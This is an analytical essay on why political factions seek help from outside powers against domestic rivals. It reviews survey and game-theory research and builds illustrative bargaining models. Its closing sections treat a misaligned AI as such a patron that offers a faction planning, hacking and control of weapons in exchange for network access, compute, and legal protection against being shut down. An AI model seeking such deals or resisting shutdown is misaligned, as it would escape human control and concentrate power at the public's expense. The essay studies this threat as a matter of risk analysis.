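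Drezner's version covers opposition parties as well as rulers, and it replaces the fear of death with the fear of what the other party will do in office. David's two conditions, weak legitimacy and high stakes, still partly hold. In a *Washington Post* and University of Maryland poll that December, only about three in ten Republicans said Joe Biden had legitimately won the 2020 election. The stakes were unusually high for Donald Trump, who was facing two federal prosecutions that the Justice Department dropped after he won in 2024. Most American politicians who lose, though, can move to another job, such as one at a law firm.

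Parties may seek outside help against their rivals even without strong polarization. In 1968, when the two parties were much closer in policy than they are now, Richard Nixon's campaign encouraged South Vietnam to stay away from peace talks that might have helped his opponent, Hubert Humphrey. Three days before the election, South Vietnam's president announced that he would not attend. He had his own reasons to distrust the talks, so the campaign may not have changed his decision. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened in another country's election to help one side. Levin argues that they rarely did so without a local party's cooperation.

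So politicians may seek help abroad even when they do not fear a coup, but they probably will not concede much for it unless they do. Parties in these cases mostly wanted money, publicity or a well-timed announcement, and they seldom offered territory in return. President Daru of Sarra was willing to give up a valley because he expected to lose everything otherwise.

### Ukraine, Israel and the 2024 election

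Drezner's clearest example was aid to Ukraine. Biden asked Congress for more money in August 2023, and Republican senators refused to approve it unless the government did more to secure the border with Mexico. Drezner saw two reasons for them to avoid any deal before the election. The border was a winning issue, which a party would rather not solve in an election year. And if Ukraine was going to collapse, Republicans who supported Trump would prefer that it happen while Biden was president, as it had in Afghanistan. Drezner called the dispute an excellent test of whether Republicans would put party ahead of national security, and said he did not know how it would turn out.

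In February 2024 negotiators from both parties published a border deal. Trump urged Republicans to reject it, and only four Republican senators voted to take it up. The Senate then passed the aid for Ukraine without the border measures by 70 to 29, with 22 Republicans in favour. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, held the bill back for two months, during which the Ukrainian army, short of shells, lost Avdiivka. On 20 April the House approved about $61 billion for Ukraine by 311 to 112. Republicans cast all 112 votes against it, but 101 other Republicans voted in favour.

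Drezner was right about the border, since Republicans rejected a deal they had demanded. But keeping a grievance alive until election day is ordinary electioneering and needs no foreign partner. He was mostly wrong to worry about Ukraine, because the aid passed more than six months before the election. The 112 House Republicans who voted against it seem to have disliked the policy itself, as did many of their voters. If they had been siding against Biden, they should have lost interest in blocking aid once he left office, but many still opposed it under Trump in 2025. Nor did they ask Russia for anything, although it benefited from the delay.

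The second example was Israel. In a *New York Times* and Siena College poll that Drezner cites, Trump was winning 21% of the young 2020 Biden voters who sympathised more with the Palestinians than with Israel, compared with 12% of other young Biden voters. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, might therefore prolong the war in Gaza to help Trump return to office. Drezner called this "doubtful". Trump had criticised Netanyahu just after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and nobody knew whether Netanyahu would still be in office by the election.

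He did last, the war went on past the election, and Trump won. A ceasefire began on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump's inauguration. This looks like what Drezner described, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Netanyahu was worried about his coalition because two far-right parties were threatening to leave it if he ended the war. Biden said in October 2024 that he did not know whether Netanyahu was trying to influence the election. Even if he was, the roles are unexpected, because Netanyahu would have been the one using a foreign partner to survive at home, by influencing American voters.

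In the summer of 2024 Iranian hackers stole documents from Trump's campaign and emailed excerpts to people connected with Biden's. American security agencies said they had no information that any of the recipients had replied. Kamala Harris's campaign, which had taken over from Biden's, said the messages looked like spam. The recipients may therefore not have recognised the offer, so their apparent failure to reply is weak evidence that they refused it on principle.

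### Excusing, welcoming, asking and obeying

Much of the argument about foreign interference treats four different acts as one. People who excuse foreign help learn about it afterwards and do not punish anyone for it. People who welcome it are glad to have it and want to be closer to the helper. People who ask for it start the relationship, sometimes by promising a favour in return. People who obey do what the helper wants, including things they would otherwise have refused.

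Politicians have provided examples of most of these. Trump welcomed foreign help in a June 2019 interview when he said of information from foreign governments about his opponents, "I think I'd take it" (Tomz and Weeks 2019, *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*). That July he asked for it, requesting that Ukraine's president investigate Biden. Diarmait Mac Murchada went further and did homage to Henry II, which at least formally committed him to obey.

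A survey in which most people excuse foreign help is weak evidence that any of them would obey the helper, because obeying could require a voter to make large sacrifices and excusing the help requires almost none.

The American political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks have studied excusing in the most detail. For *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), they gave Americans scenarios in which a foreign country took sides in a presidential election, for example by endorsing a candidate or running a covert operation, and varied which party it favoured. Respondents were more likely to condemn the intervention, lose faith in democracy and want to retaliate when it helped the other party than when it helped their own. Even modest forms of intervention divided them in this way. They opposed a military response whichever party the intervention helped.

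This double standard is limited, because people who condemn interference less do not necessarily favour it. A Democrat who is only mildly annoyed by a foreign endorsement of a Democrat has not sided with anybody. The favoured side's reluctance to retaliate may matter more in practice, since a foreign government that interferes can expect half the country to resist doing anything about it, even if the other half is angry.

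In *Taking Sides in Other People's Elections*, Corstange and Marinov (2012) studied something closer to welcoming, in Lebanon. In the 2009 parliamentary election, the United States favoured one coalition and Iran favoured the other, whose strongest member was Hezbollah, a Shia party and militia that Iran arms. Just over two weeks before the vote, Vice-President Biden said in Beirut that American aid would depend on the next government's make-up and policies.

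Corstange and Marinov distinguish outsiders who back particular candidates from outsiders who support the democratic process whoever wins. They expected a partisan message to divide the two sides over relations with the outsider, with the favored side wanting closer ties and the other side more distant ones. They expected a message supporting the process to bring the two sides closer together. Their survey experiment supported the claim that taking sides polarizes voters.

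Wanting closer ties with a country because it helped one's party goes well beyond excusing that help. But in Lebanon it is hard to tell whether such a wish comes from domestic rivalry or from loyalty to Iran. Many Hezbollah supporters share a faith with Iran and have received schools and clinics paid for with its money, so they may have wanted closer ties even without domestic rivals. A reminder of Iran's support could have brought out this existing attachment as easily as it prompted them to consider how Iran could help them against their rivals.

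### Candidates who ask for help

Tomz and Weeks later studied how voters react when candidates ask for foreign help. *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help* describes their experiments in a nationally representative survey of American adults in 2023. Respondents read about a presidential candidate who had asked a foreign country for endorsements, advertisements or an investigation of the opponent. The researchers varied whether the country was an ally, whether the candidate had promised something in return, and whether party leaders defended the request or cast doubt on it.

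When there was no doubt that the candidate had asked, 73% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans still preferred their own party's candidate. Some of the other quarter would not have supported their party's candidate anyway, so the proportion who changed their minds because of the request must have been smaller.

Voters were more forgiving of a candidate who asked Canada or Britain for help than of one who asked China or Russia, and more forgiving when the candidate had promised nothing in return. They also reacted less harshly when party leaders defended the candidate or when the facts were disputed. Voters who withdrew their support saw the candidate as less ethical, less competent and further from their own policy views. They were mainly swing voters and members of the candidate's own party, since the other party's voters did not support the candidate to begin with.

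Tomz and Weeks see some hope in this, because a small group of voters deserting their party's candidate can decide a close election. That gives candidates a reason not to ask for outside help. It is less clear whether that reason would be enough, because party leaders will nearly always make excuses for a real candidate, and the same survey found that excuses help.

The respondents were deciding whether to excuse someone else for asking for foreign help, in a contest between a candidate they already supported and one they opposed. None of these experiments measured whether people would obey the foreign country. A survey measuring that would have to ask people whether they would accept a policy they disliked because the country that helped their party had demanded it.

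### The price of voting for the other side

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, studied a choice that may help explain why people who dislike foreign interference would vote for a candidate who invites it, although their study involved no foreign power. In August and September 2018, they asked 1,691 Americans to choose repeatedly between two candidates for a state legislature, for a total of 21,604 choices. Each candidate had a randomly chosen age, profession, party and set of policies. Some also had an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, ignoring court rulings by the other party's judges, or prosecuting journalists who would not reveal their sources.

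One to three weeks earlier, the great majority of the same respondents had rated these practices as undemocratic. Yet an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote only from 50% to 38.3%. In the combinations of party and policy typical of real elections, the loss was just 3.5 points.

Respondents punished their own party's candidates less for undemocratic positions than they punished the other party's. When the two candidates came from different parties, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate if neither had taken an undemocratic position, and 54.8% did if that candidate had, so about one in eight of the candidate's own supporters deserted. A candidate of the other party who had taken an undemocratic position lost about a third of the respondents who would otherwise have crossed over. Respondents punished candidates more harshly for extramarital affairs and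 for underpaying taxes than for any of the undemocratic positions.

Graham and Svolik explain the pattern with a simple model. On a single issue, the value that a voter at position *x* places on candidate *j* is

*u* = −*a*(*x* − *x*ⱼ)² − *δM*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the candidate's position, *a* is how much the voter cares about the issue, *M*ⱼ is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 if not, and *δ* is how much the voter minds a candidate being undemocratic. The voter picks the candidate with the higher value.

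Suppose positions run from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, with *a* = 1 and *δ* = 8, and a voter stands at 5.8, slightly right of centre. The left-wing candidate respects the rules and stands at 3, while the right-wing candidate breaks them and stands at 7. The left-wing candidate is worth −2.8², or −7.84, to this voter, and the right-wing one is worth −1.2² − 8, or −9.44, so the voter chooses the left-wing candidate despite being closer to the right-wing one. If the candidates stand at 1 and 9 instead, the left-wing one is worth −23.04 and the right-wing one −18.24, so the same voter supports the rule-breaker.

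The voter minds the violation exactly as much as before and now finds the right-wing candidate less attractive, but the alternative has become much worse. This voter is siding out of rivalry, and the arithmetic would be the same if *M* stood for taking help from a foreign power. The experimental results fit this account reasonably well. When the candidates' policies were the same, or their differences cancelled out, 15.9% of respondents deserted the undemocratic candidate, and the figure fell substantially as the policies moved apart.

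Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Graham and Svolik also studied votes in a real election. The day before a special election in Montana in May 2017, the Republican candidate for Congress, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had asked him about health care. Many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared how postal and election-day votes in each precinct had shifted since the previous November, using the postal votes to estimate what would have happened without the assault. Voters punished Gianforte by crossing party lines only in moderate precincts, and he won. Assaulting a reporter is not much like attacking elections, let alone making a deal with a foreign government.

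The model depends on how far apart the candidates are, not on how much people hate the other party. Several American experiments made people less hostile to the other party but found little or no effect on their commitment to democratic norms. If the same is true of foreign help, voters could excuse it without much hatred, just because they thought the other side's policies were very bad. Friendlier relations between the parties might then do little to reduce people's willingness to accept outside help.

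### Whether a common threat unites rivals

An old reply to all this is that people forget their quarrels when an outsider threatens them. If so, an outside power dangerous enough to matter would unite domestic rivals. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, points out that the usual evidence for this is the contrast between the Cold War and the decades after it. Much else changed in American politics at the same time, so she ran three tests of her own.

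Her first test measured how differently Democrats and Republicans talked about foreign adversaries in congressional speeches, and whether that gap narrowed when an adversary caused a security crisis. In the past it sometimes did, but many recent crises coincided with more partisan language. Her second test compared how Democrats and Republicans rated the president in Gallup polls. The gap narrowed by about six to eight percentage points during a crisis and then largely returned, while in election years it was about twelve points wider. Even the unity after the attacks of September 2001 was gone within two years.

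For the third test, in June 2019, Myrick surveyed 2,500 American adults and gave most of them a short report on the threat from China. Some read that it came from nonpartisan experts and others that it came from the Trump administration. The report from experts brought Democrats and Republicans closer together in how threatening they thought China was. When the report was attributed to the Trump administration, Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not, leaving the gap twice as large as among people who had read no report.

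Neither version made the parties like each other more. Myrick asked people to rate each party from 0 to 100, and those who had read no report rated their own party 53 points higher than the other on average. Reading about China reduced this difference by one to three points, too little to distinguish from chance. Other researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and found no reduction on any of four measures of hostility. This time, though, both parties' supporters became more willing to get tough with China, whether the warning came from Biden, Trump or the experts. The parties largely agreed about China by then, so it mattered less who gave the warning.

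Other researchers have found that threats can unite people. In survey experiments about China, Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us and Them*, found that a vivid threat reduced polarization only when combined with agreement among policymakers. But the combination also made people more willing to break the rules on using force against China. In another experiment, reminding Americans of Russia's invasion of Ukraine modestly reduced their hostility towards the other party and made them more cooperative in a game for money, whether or not they thought the parties disagreed about the war.

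Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, found nearly the reverse. They had 1,670 Republicans and Democrats complete an online task with a bot labelled as a member of the other party, and let them revise their answers after seeing the bot's. Republicans who had first read about a common enemy were less willing to learn from a supposed Democrat, while Democrats behaved much the same whether or not they had read about one.

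These results conflict less than they seem to. A brief reminder of a distant enemy has small effects that can go in either direction, and agreement among leaders makes unity more likely. The American experiments also only described threats in paragraphs on a screen, whereas Finland faced a real one in February 2022, when Russia, its much larger neighbour, invaded Ukraine. Finns had long disagreed, mostly along left-right lines, about joining NATO, the Western military alliance. *The Russian invasion of Ukraine selectively depolarized the Finnish NATO discussion* (2024) found that left-wing opponents of membership on Twitter soon began to share posts from its supporters, while a group of opponents built around conspiracy theories remained separate. In May, parliament voted 188 to 8 to apply for membership. Myrick suggests that threats may unite small countries with dangerous neighbours more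 than they unite the United States.

But Russia threatened all Finns, and no major party stood to gain from its help. An outside power that takes sides in a domestic contest threatens one party and helps the other. Myrick mentions that Americans widely thought Russian interference in the 2016 election had helped Trump, and that Democrats afterwards saw Russia as a much greater threat than Republicans did. If unity depends on leaders agreeing about the danger, as Schwartz and Tierney found, an outsider can prevent unity by helping one party, whose leaders then have a reason to play down the danger.

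## When joining the outsider pays

Party leaders who play down the danger of a helpful outsider may be misleading their voters, but they may also be right that the help is worth the risk. Whether it is depends on how much the outsider improves their chances of winning, how bad life would be under their rival, and what the outsider is likely to do with them afterwards. The model below combines these factors. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature.

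A faction is fighting a rival for control of a country. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the faction, and living under its rival is worth *B*, which is less than 1. If the faction fights alone, it wins with probability *q*. If it joins an outsider, it wins with a higher probability, *p*, but after the victory the outsider discards it with probability *d*. The outsider might kill the faction's leaders, for example, or leave them in office and ignore them. Being discarded is worth *X* to the faction. If the faction loses, its rival rules.

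On average, fighting alone is worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*B*, and joining is worth *p*[(1 − *d*) + *dX*] + (1 − *p*)*B*. Joining is better if

*d* < (*p* − *q*)(1 − *B*) / [*p*(1 − *X*)]

The top of the fraction is how much the outsider's help raises the faction's chance of winning, multiplied by how much the faction prefers its own rule to its rival's. The bottom is what the faction stands to lose if the outsider turns on it, multiplied by the chance of winning with the outsider's help, because the faction runs this risk only if they win together.

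Suppose the outsider raises the faction's chance of winning from 30% to 80%.

| Rival's rule (*B*) | Discarded by the outsider (*X*) | Highest acceptable *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.31 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.47 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.63 |
| −0.5 | −5 | 0.16 |

In the first row, the faction values living under the rival halfway between ruling and being discarded, so it should refuse an outsider that is more than 31% likely to turn on it. In the second row, the outsider is the same but the rival's rule is worse, so the faction can accept a risk of up to 47%. At a risk of 40% in that row, joining is worth 0.06 and fighting alone is worth −0.05.

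In the third row, the rival's rule is as bad as being discarded, but the faction should still accept at most a 63% risk of being discarded, because joining the outsider means giving up a 30% chance of winning on its own. It would join an outsider that was certain to discard it only if *B* were below −2.2, meaning that it considered its rival's rule much worse than being discarded.

The last row has the same rival as the second, but if the outsider betrayed the faction, it would do something much worse, such as killing the faction's members. The limit falls to 16%. A faction that considers only how likely a betrayal is, and not how bad it would be, could therefore make a serious mistake.

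In this model, rivalry is the faction's only reason to side with the outsider. If it hardly minded its rival, with *B* at 0.9 and *X* at −1, it should accept a risk of at most about 3%.

The limit is higher for desperate factions. If a faction has no chance of winning alone, *q* is 0 and the limit becomes (1 − *B*)/(1 − *X*), which is 75% in the second row. The chance of winning with the outsider no longer affects the limit, so even a weak outsider can be worth joining. A faction's chance of winning alone also falls if the outsider would otherwise help its rival. If that cut *q* from 0.3 to 0.1, the limit in the second row would rise from 47% to 66%.

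Another assumption of the model is that an outsider stays away if the faction refuses it. Wu Sangui could not have kept the Manchus away by refusing them, because they were already on their way. In such cases a faction loses less by joining than the formula implies.

### Uniting with the rival

The faction could also make peace with its rival and keep the outsider out. Suppose sharing power is worth 0.5 to the faction, but the rival breaks the agreement and rules alone with probability *r*. With *B* at −0.5, making peace is worth 0.5 − *r*, which is better than fighting alone as long as *r* is below 55%.

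With *X* at −1, joining the outsider is worth 0.7 − 1.6*d*. If the outsider has a 30% chance of discarding the faction, joining is worth 0.22, compared with −0.05 for fighting alone. Uniting with the rival is better still if the rival is less than 28% likely to break its word, so satisfying the inequality means only that joining is better than fighting alone. With *X* at −5, the same 28% threshold applies when the outsider has only a 10% chance of discarding the faction.

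The faction has to compare its rival's promise with the outsider's, as Tlaxcala did when it weighed Cuitlahuac's offer against Cortés's. The comparison is harder when the factions hate each other, because each may value a shared government at much less than 0.5 and expect the other to cheat.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Promises of this kind run into the commitment problem, because nobody can make the stronger party keep its word. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this problem explains many wars better than secrecy does. On the secrecy account, two sides fight because each hides its strength, so they cannot agree on a settlement. Powell thinks this often explains long wars poorly, since years of fighting should reveal who is stronger. He finds a common mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over territory that would make its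 owner stronger. In each case power may shift quickly, and the side that gains it would have no reason to honour an earlier bargain.

An alliance with an outsider can cause such a shift if it succeeds. The outsider needs the faction until they win but may not need it afterwards, so the faction can lose its bargaining power just when it expects its reward.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, work out which alliances can survive when nobody can enforce a promise. In their model, each member of a group, such as a junta, has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half the total can remove everyone else, and the survivors can then do the same to one another.

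A coalition is stable, or "self-enforcing", if no subgroup is both strong enough to remove the others and stable itself. The second condition matters because people will not join a purge if they expect to be its next victims. Since one person alone is always stable, two people with unequal power never are, because the stronger has more than half the power and can remove the weaker.

If three people have powers 3, 4 and 5, nobody holds more than half of the total of 12, so nobody can rule alone. Any two of them could remove the third. But if the person with 4 joined the person with 5 to remove the weakest, the person with 5 would then hold more than half of the remaining 9 and would remove the person with 4. The weaker partner in every possible pair faces this danger and refuses, so all three survive, even if they don't trust or like each other.

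If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins, the total is 22, and the three weaker people together have 12, just over half. They can remove the strongest and would then be stable, as before. None of them can safely side with the strongest instead, because 10 is more than any two of them have combined. So the three unite against the strongest without a binding agreement.

The result is different for powers 5, 5 and 4. The two equals together hold 10 of the 14, which is enough to remove the third person. Neither holds more than half of the pair's power, so neither could then remove the other. This requires exact equality. If one of them had 5.01, no pair would be stable and all three would survive.

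Under the same rule, a domestic faction may want an outsider to stay, even without admiring it, because the outsider is its only protection against a stronger rival. Suppose two factions have powers 5 and 4 and the outsider has 8. Together the factions could expel the outsider, but the weaker one would then be alone with the stronger, so it should refuse, and the outsider stays. If both factions had power 5, they would expel it.

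Timing also matters. In the case with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker people can unite to defeat the strongest, who does not yet have more than half of the total. If the strongest grew to 13, that person could remove all three even if they united. Acemoglu and his co-authors treat power as fixed, so a growing outsider is an extension of their model. This extension suggests that factions should not wait to see whether an outsider keeps its promises if it is getting stronger.

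The model's other assumptions are strong too. Everyone knows everyone else's power, foresees every later purge and wants as large a share of power as possible. The stronger side always wins, and nobody who is purged returns. Raising the share of power needed for a purge can also cause one. If a purge took more than 60% of the power instead of more than half, the people with 4 and 5 could safely remove the one with 3, because the one with 5 would then hold only 56% of the remaining power, too little to purge the one with 4.

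Real alliances in civil wars are much less settled. In *A Theory of Warring Group Alliances and Fractionalization in Multiparty Civil Wars* (2012), a chapter of a book on Afghanistan and Bosnia, the political scientist Fotini Christia argues that armed groups want an alliance strong enough to win but small enough that they don't have to share much power. The strongest group cannot credibly promise to spare the others after the war, so a weaker partner often leaves the winning side for the losing one, hoping to be relatively stronger in another winning alliance. It does this even though it prolongs the war. Groups also find it hard to judge who is winning, so they keep changing sides.

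Christia found that a shared history and a reputation for trustworthiness made little difference to this problem, and that shared religion or language did not reliably decide alliances. Leaders chose useful allies and then justified the choice to their followers by pointing to something the groups had in common. If she is right, a faction's praise for its patron is poor evidence of loyalty.

### When allies distrust each other

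Niou and Zeigler (2019) argue in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* that distrust can make an alliance stronger. If they are right, distrust alone is not enough reason for a faction to rule out an outsider. In their model, three players each divide their resources between fighting and peaceful uses, and two of them ally against the third. A side's chance of winning is its share of all the resources spent on fighting, and the winners take what the loser did not spend. There is also some probability that the allies will fight each other.

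Suppose all three players have equal resources. If the allies trust each other completely, each spends about 30% of its resources on fighting and relies on the other to do the rest. They win only 44% of the time, although they have two-thirds of the resources. If there is a 50% chance that the alliance will collapse, each spends about 46%, because its weapons also protect it against its ally. Their chance of winning then rises to 56%.

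Niou and Zeigler conclude that players may rationally prefer a partner they distrust. This is true in their model, but the advantage is small. With equal resources, their formula gives each ally a payoff of 0.1235 with complete trust and at most 0.125 with distrust. The gain is only about 1% because the extra weapons come out of the allies' own resources. Once the chance that the alliance collapses is above one-half, the allies would be better off trusting each other.

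Their comparison of partners is more useful. A player with 30% of the resources can ally with another player of the same size against a third that has 40%, or it can join the larger player. It does better with its equal, even if that alliance has a 50% chance of collapsing and the alliance with the larger player only 25%. The payoff is 0.123 with the equal and 0.107 with the larger player. A larger partner can use the smaller one's fear to leave it with more of the burden. The smaller player should join the larger only if it is nearly certain that the larger will not turn on it. Their conclusion is roughly "Bandwagon with friends, but balance with enemies". For a faction with a domestic rival of its own size and a stronger outsider, this favours allying with the rival, even if the faction distrusts the rival more than the outsider.

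As evidence, they cite Zeigler's 2016 finding that about 75% of rebel alliances in civil wars were between groups that had fought each other or were ideologically opposed. Civil war also returned more often after such alliances. The 75% figure means little unless we know what share of the possible partners were former enemies or ideological opponents. If every rebel group in a country had fought the others, every alliance there would be between former enemies.

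Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, tested how people treat an ally after winning. They had 282 people at the University of Munich play 24 rounds of a game for a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10. Two allies competed against a third player by paying for a better chance of winning. If the allies won, they could split the prize equally or compete again for all of it. When either ally wanted to compete again, the two nearly always did.

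Splitting gave each ally 225 tokens. In a second contest, players who cared only about money would each spend 112.5 tokens and could expect to keep 112.5. Some allies fought anyway, and on average they spent about 165 tokens each and kept about 60.

Fights were more likely when the peaceful split was unequal, even though the disadvantaged player would have received 135 tokens, more than the contest was worth to someone who cared only about money. In another version, the allies publicly declared beforehand whether they meant to split the prize. Most said they would, but the declarations did not make fights less likely. Fights were also more common when one ally had contributed much more than the other to the joint victory.

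The experiment also contradicts Niou and Zeigler on one point. Allies who expected to fight each other afterward made less effort against the common enemy, because they had less to gain by winning. In the experiment, tokens spent on the first contest were gone before the second, whereas in Niou and Zeigler's model the weapons an ally buys for the common war also defend it against its partner. Distrust is therefore more likely to strengthen an alliance of armies than an alliance of parties that spend their money on an election. Distrust does not make the promises more believable in either case.

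Players in the experiment were anonymous and lost nothing by making declarations, so politicians with reputations to protect might keep their word more often. Still, players broke up alliances even when it left them worse off and they had no history with each other, and real factions have much more to quarrel about.

### A movement that does not unite

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to disputes about AI. They try to explain why people whose work AI is already replacing, such as illustrators, get little support from those it may replace later. In their model, one movement wants to restrict AI to uses that support human workers, and the other wants to deploy it without such limits. The first movement's opponent is therefore made up of people and companies, not an AI system acting on its own goals.

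The two movements fight a series of battles along a line. The first movement has *m* parts and the second has *n*. Each battle involves one part from each side, and the loser gives up a position. A side wins the conflict when it has pushed the other off the end of the line. If the second movement has *s* times the total strength of the first, the first wins the whole conflict with probability

*W* = [1 − (*sm*/*n*)ᵐ] / [1 − (*sm*/*n*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ]

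unless *sm* equals *n*, when the probability is *m*/(*m* + *n*).

Suppose the opponent is united and twice as strong as the movement, so *n* is 1 and *s* is 2. If the movement is united, it fights a single battle and wins one time in three. If it splits into two parts, each part faces an opponent four times as strong and wins only one battle in five. The movement can lose one battle and still recover, so its overall chance is slightly higher, at 15/63, or 0.24. Merging the parts raises that chance to 0.33.

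Each member has to pay a cost, *c*, to form the wider coalition, whether or not it wins. Victory brings a benefit, *b*, in every later period. Joining pays only if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the total discounted benefit, is greater than the cost:

(*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *b*/(*e*ʳ − 1) > *c*

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are the chances of winning with one part and with two, and *r* is the rate at which the member discounts the future. The increase from *W*₁ to *W*₂ in this example is about 0.095, so the discounted benefit must be at least 10.5 times the cost. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year would join if the yearly benefit were a little over half the cost. At 50% a year, the yearly benefit would have to be almost seven times the cost.

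Park and Tegmark call the second person "myopic", and describe three other kinds of member who will not join. "Naive" members underestimate how much the opponent's victory would hurt them. "Defeatists" think the opponent is so strong that unity would not help, while "complacent" members think it is so weak that they will win anyway. The formula supports the reasoning of the last two groups. Merging two parts adds 9.5 percentage points to the chance of winning if the opponent is twice as strong, but only half a point if it is a hundred times as strong and two points if it is 0.6 times as strong. If the opponent is less than half as strong, the movement has a better chance when split in two, because the opponent then has to win more battles. Unity is therefore worthwhile only against a strong opponent that the movement still has some chance of beating.

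Park and Tegmark call a member a "collaborationist" if *b* is negative for him, meaning he thinks he will lose if his own side wins. He would refuse to join the wider coalition even if he had to give up nothing to do so, because he wants it to fail. Their main examples are people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor and people who earn very high salaries by building systems that replace other workers.

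Their definition does not distinguish loyalty from rivalry. A member's gain from his own side's victory, *b*, depends partly on who would govern afterwards. If that would be his worst domestic enemy, *b* could be negative even though he dislikes everything the outsider stands for. Until his enemy lost influence in the coalition, he would behave just like someone who admired the outsider. Then *b* would become positive and he would have a reason to come back. Condemning him as a traitor would do little to change his calculation, though sharing power with him might.

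The model has little historical support. Park and Tegmark cite Napoleon's victories over divided armies in Italy and an anti-litter campaign that packaging companies funded to shift responsibility from themselves to consumers. These cases show that dividing opponents sometimes works, but Park and Tegmark chose them for that reason. In the model, any member can veto the wider coalition, so nobody can enjoy the benefits of unity while leaving the work to others. People in real movements can do this, which probably makes unity harder to achieve than the formula implies.

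### Bad bargains

Factions sometimes join outsiders that they should refuse by these calculations, partly because they misjudge the numbers. In the case where *B* is −0.5 and *X* is −1, a faction that puts its chance of being discarded at 20% would expect joining to be worth 0.38. If the true chance is 50%, joining is worth −0.10, slightly less than fighting alone. The outsider has an incentive to encourage this mistake, and the faction usually has no record of similar cases to help correct it. Factions may also underestimate how bad *X* is. Leaders who expect at worst to lose their offices will accept far too much risk if the outsider might kill them.

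A leader's short time horizon can have an even larger effect. Suppose the outsider lets the faction rule for ten years and then discards it, with a payoff of −5. A leader who discounts the future at 5% a year should join only if the risk of this is no more than about 26%. A leader who discounts it at 20% would join even if the betrayal were certain, because ten good years would outweigh everything afterwards. Wu Sangui's bargain ruined his family only after almost thirty years, so it may still have looked good to him in 1644. Discounting heavily is not necessarily a mistake for an old or frightened leader, but the faction's younger members may be making a mistake by following him.

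Hatred can lower *B*. If a faction detests its rival after thinking carefully about how the rival would govern, a low *B* reflects its real preferences, and accepting a large risk is reasonable. But people can also exaggerate how badly their opponents would treat them, and in the formula a mistakenly low *B* favors joining the outsider just as much as an accurate one. Some may also get satisfaction from the rival's defeat. Ke and colleagues suggest that their players may have given up money to fight out of spite or a dislike of ending up behind someone else. Either motive could lead a faction to prefer an outsider that ruins everyone to a rival that wins.

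A faction that fears a rival will also accept worse treatment from its protector. *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padro i Miquel 2006) describes this for rulers who depend on one ethnic group, with post-colonial Africa in mind. The ruler taxes his own supporters heavily but taxes the other group more. His supporters could remove him, but they might then get a ruler from the other group, who would treat them worse, and they would have no reason to believe a promise that he wouldn't. They therefore go on supporting a ruler who steals from them. When one group puts up with more theft, its ruler can also take more from the other group, which makes the other group more afraid and less able to control its own leaders.

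Suppose instead that the outsider never discards the faction but demands part of the value of ruling in return for protection. With the same chances as before, the faction would give up as much as 63% of that value if *B* is 0, and 94% if *B* is −0.5. At *B* = −1 it would give up more than the whole value, leaving it with a government it would have considered worthless if it had no rival to fear. The outsider can therefore get better terms by making the rival look worse, without giving any more help.

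## A misaligned AI as the outside power

Like other patrons, a misaligned AI would offer a faction help in exchange for something. It would be unusual in that it could make the faction think worse of its rival from inside the faction's own offices, where staff may already use it to write briefings and predict what their opponents will do next. A foreign patron has to do this from abroad.

Saying that a misaligned AI "wants" something is a convenient way to say that it reliably acts as if it had that goal, whatever may or may not go on inside it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) builds a bargaining model on this kind of language and uses it only in this sense, which is all the argument requires.

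### What it could offer, and its price

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, but it also shows what an AI could offer them. Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategic planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, which was far beyond the systems of April 2025. It estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock. A faction with such help might plan and argue better than its rival, earn a great deal of money, and take control of the army's drones and computers.

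Forethought's most important observation is that even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. An AI that did their work would remove this limit. Daru, the invented president who feared his own officers, chose Borea because it offered bodyguards. An AI that controlled the guards' weapons would suit him better, as long as it obeyed him.

In return, a misaligned AI might ask for access to government networks, or for computer chips and electricity. It might want legal protection, such as a rule against shutting it down. Or it might only want its partners to do nothing while it expanded. At the start, a faction would give up much less by agreeing to these terms than by handing over a naval base or a province. Diarmait had to promise Strongbow a kingdom, but a party could give an AI what it wanted by letting a bill die in committee, and few voters would notice.

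A small payment to the AI can do more harm than its size suggests if it makes the AI stronger. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, which is about deals between AIs and their developers, sorts payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring. Payments that rank high on both are the most likely to help it take over later. Computing power and legal protection are probably in that group. Some misaligned AIs might be easier and safer to satisfy, such as one that only cares about high scores in training, but a faction would have to know which kind it was dealing with.

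### How it differs from a foreign patron

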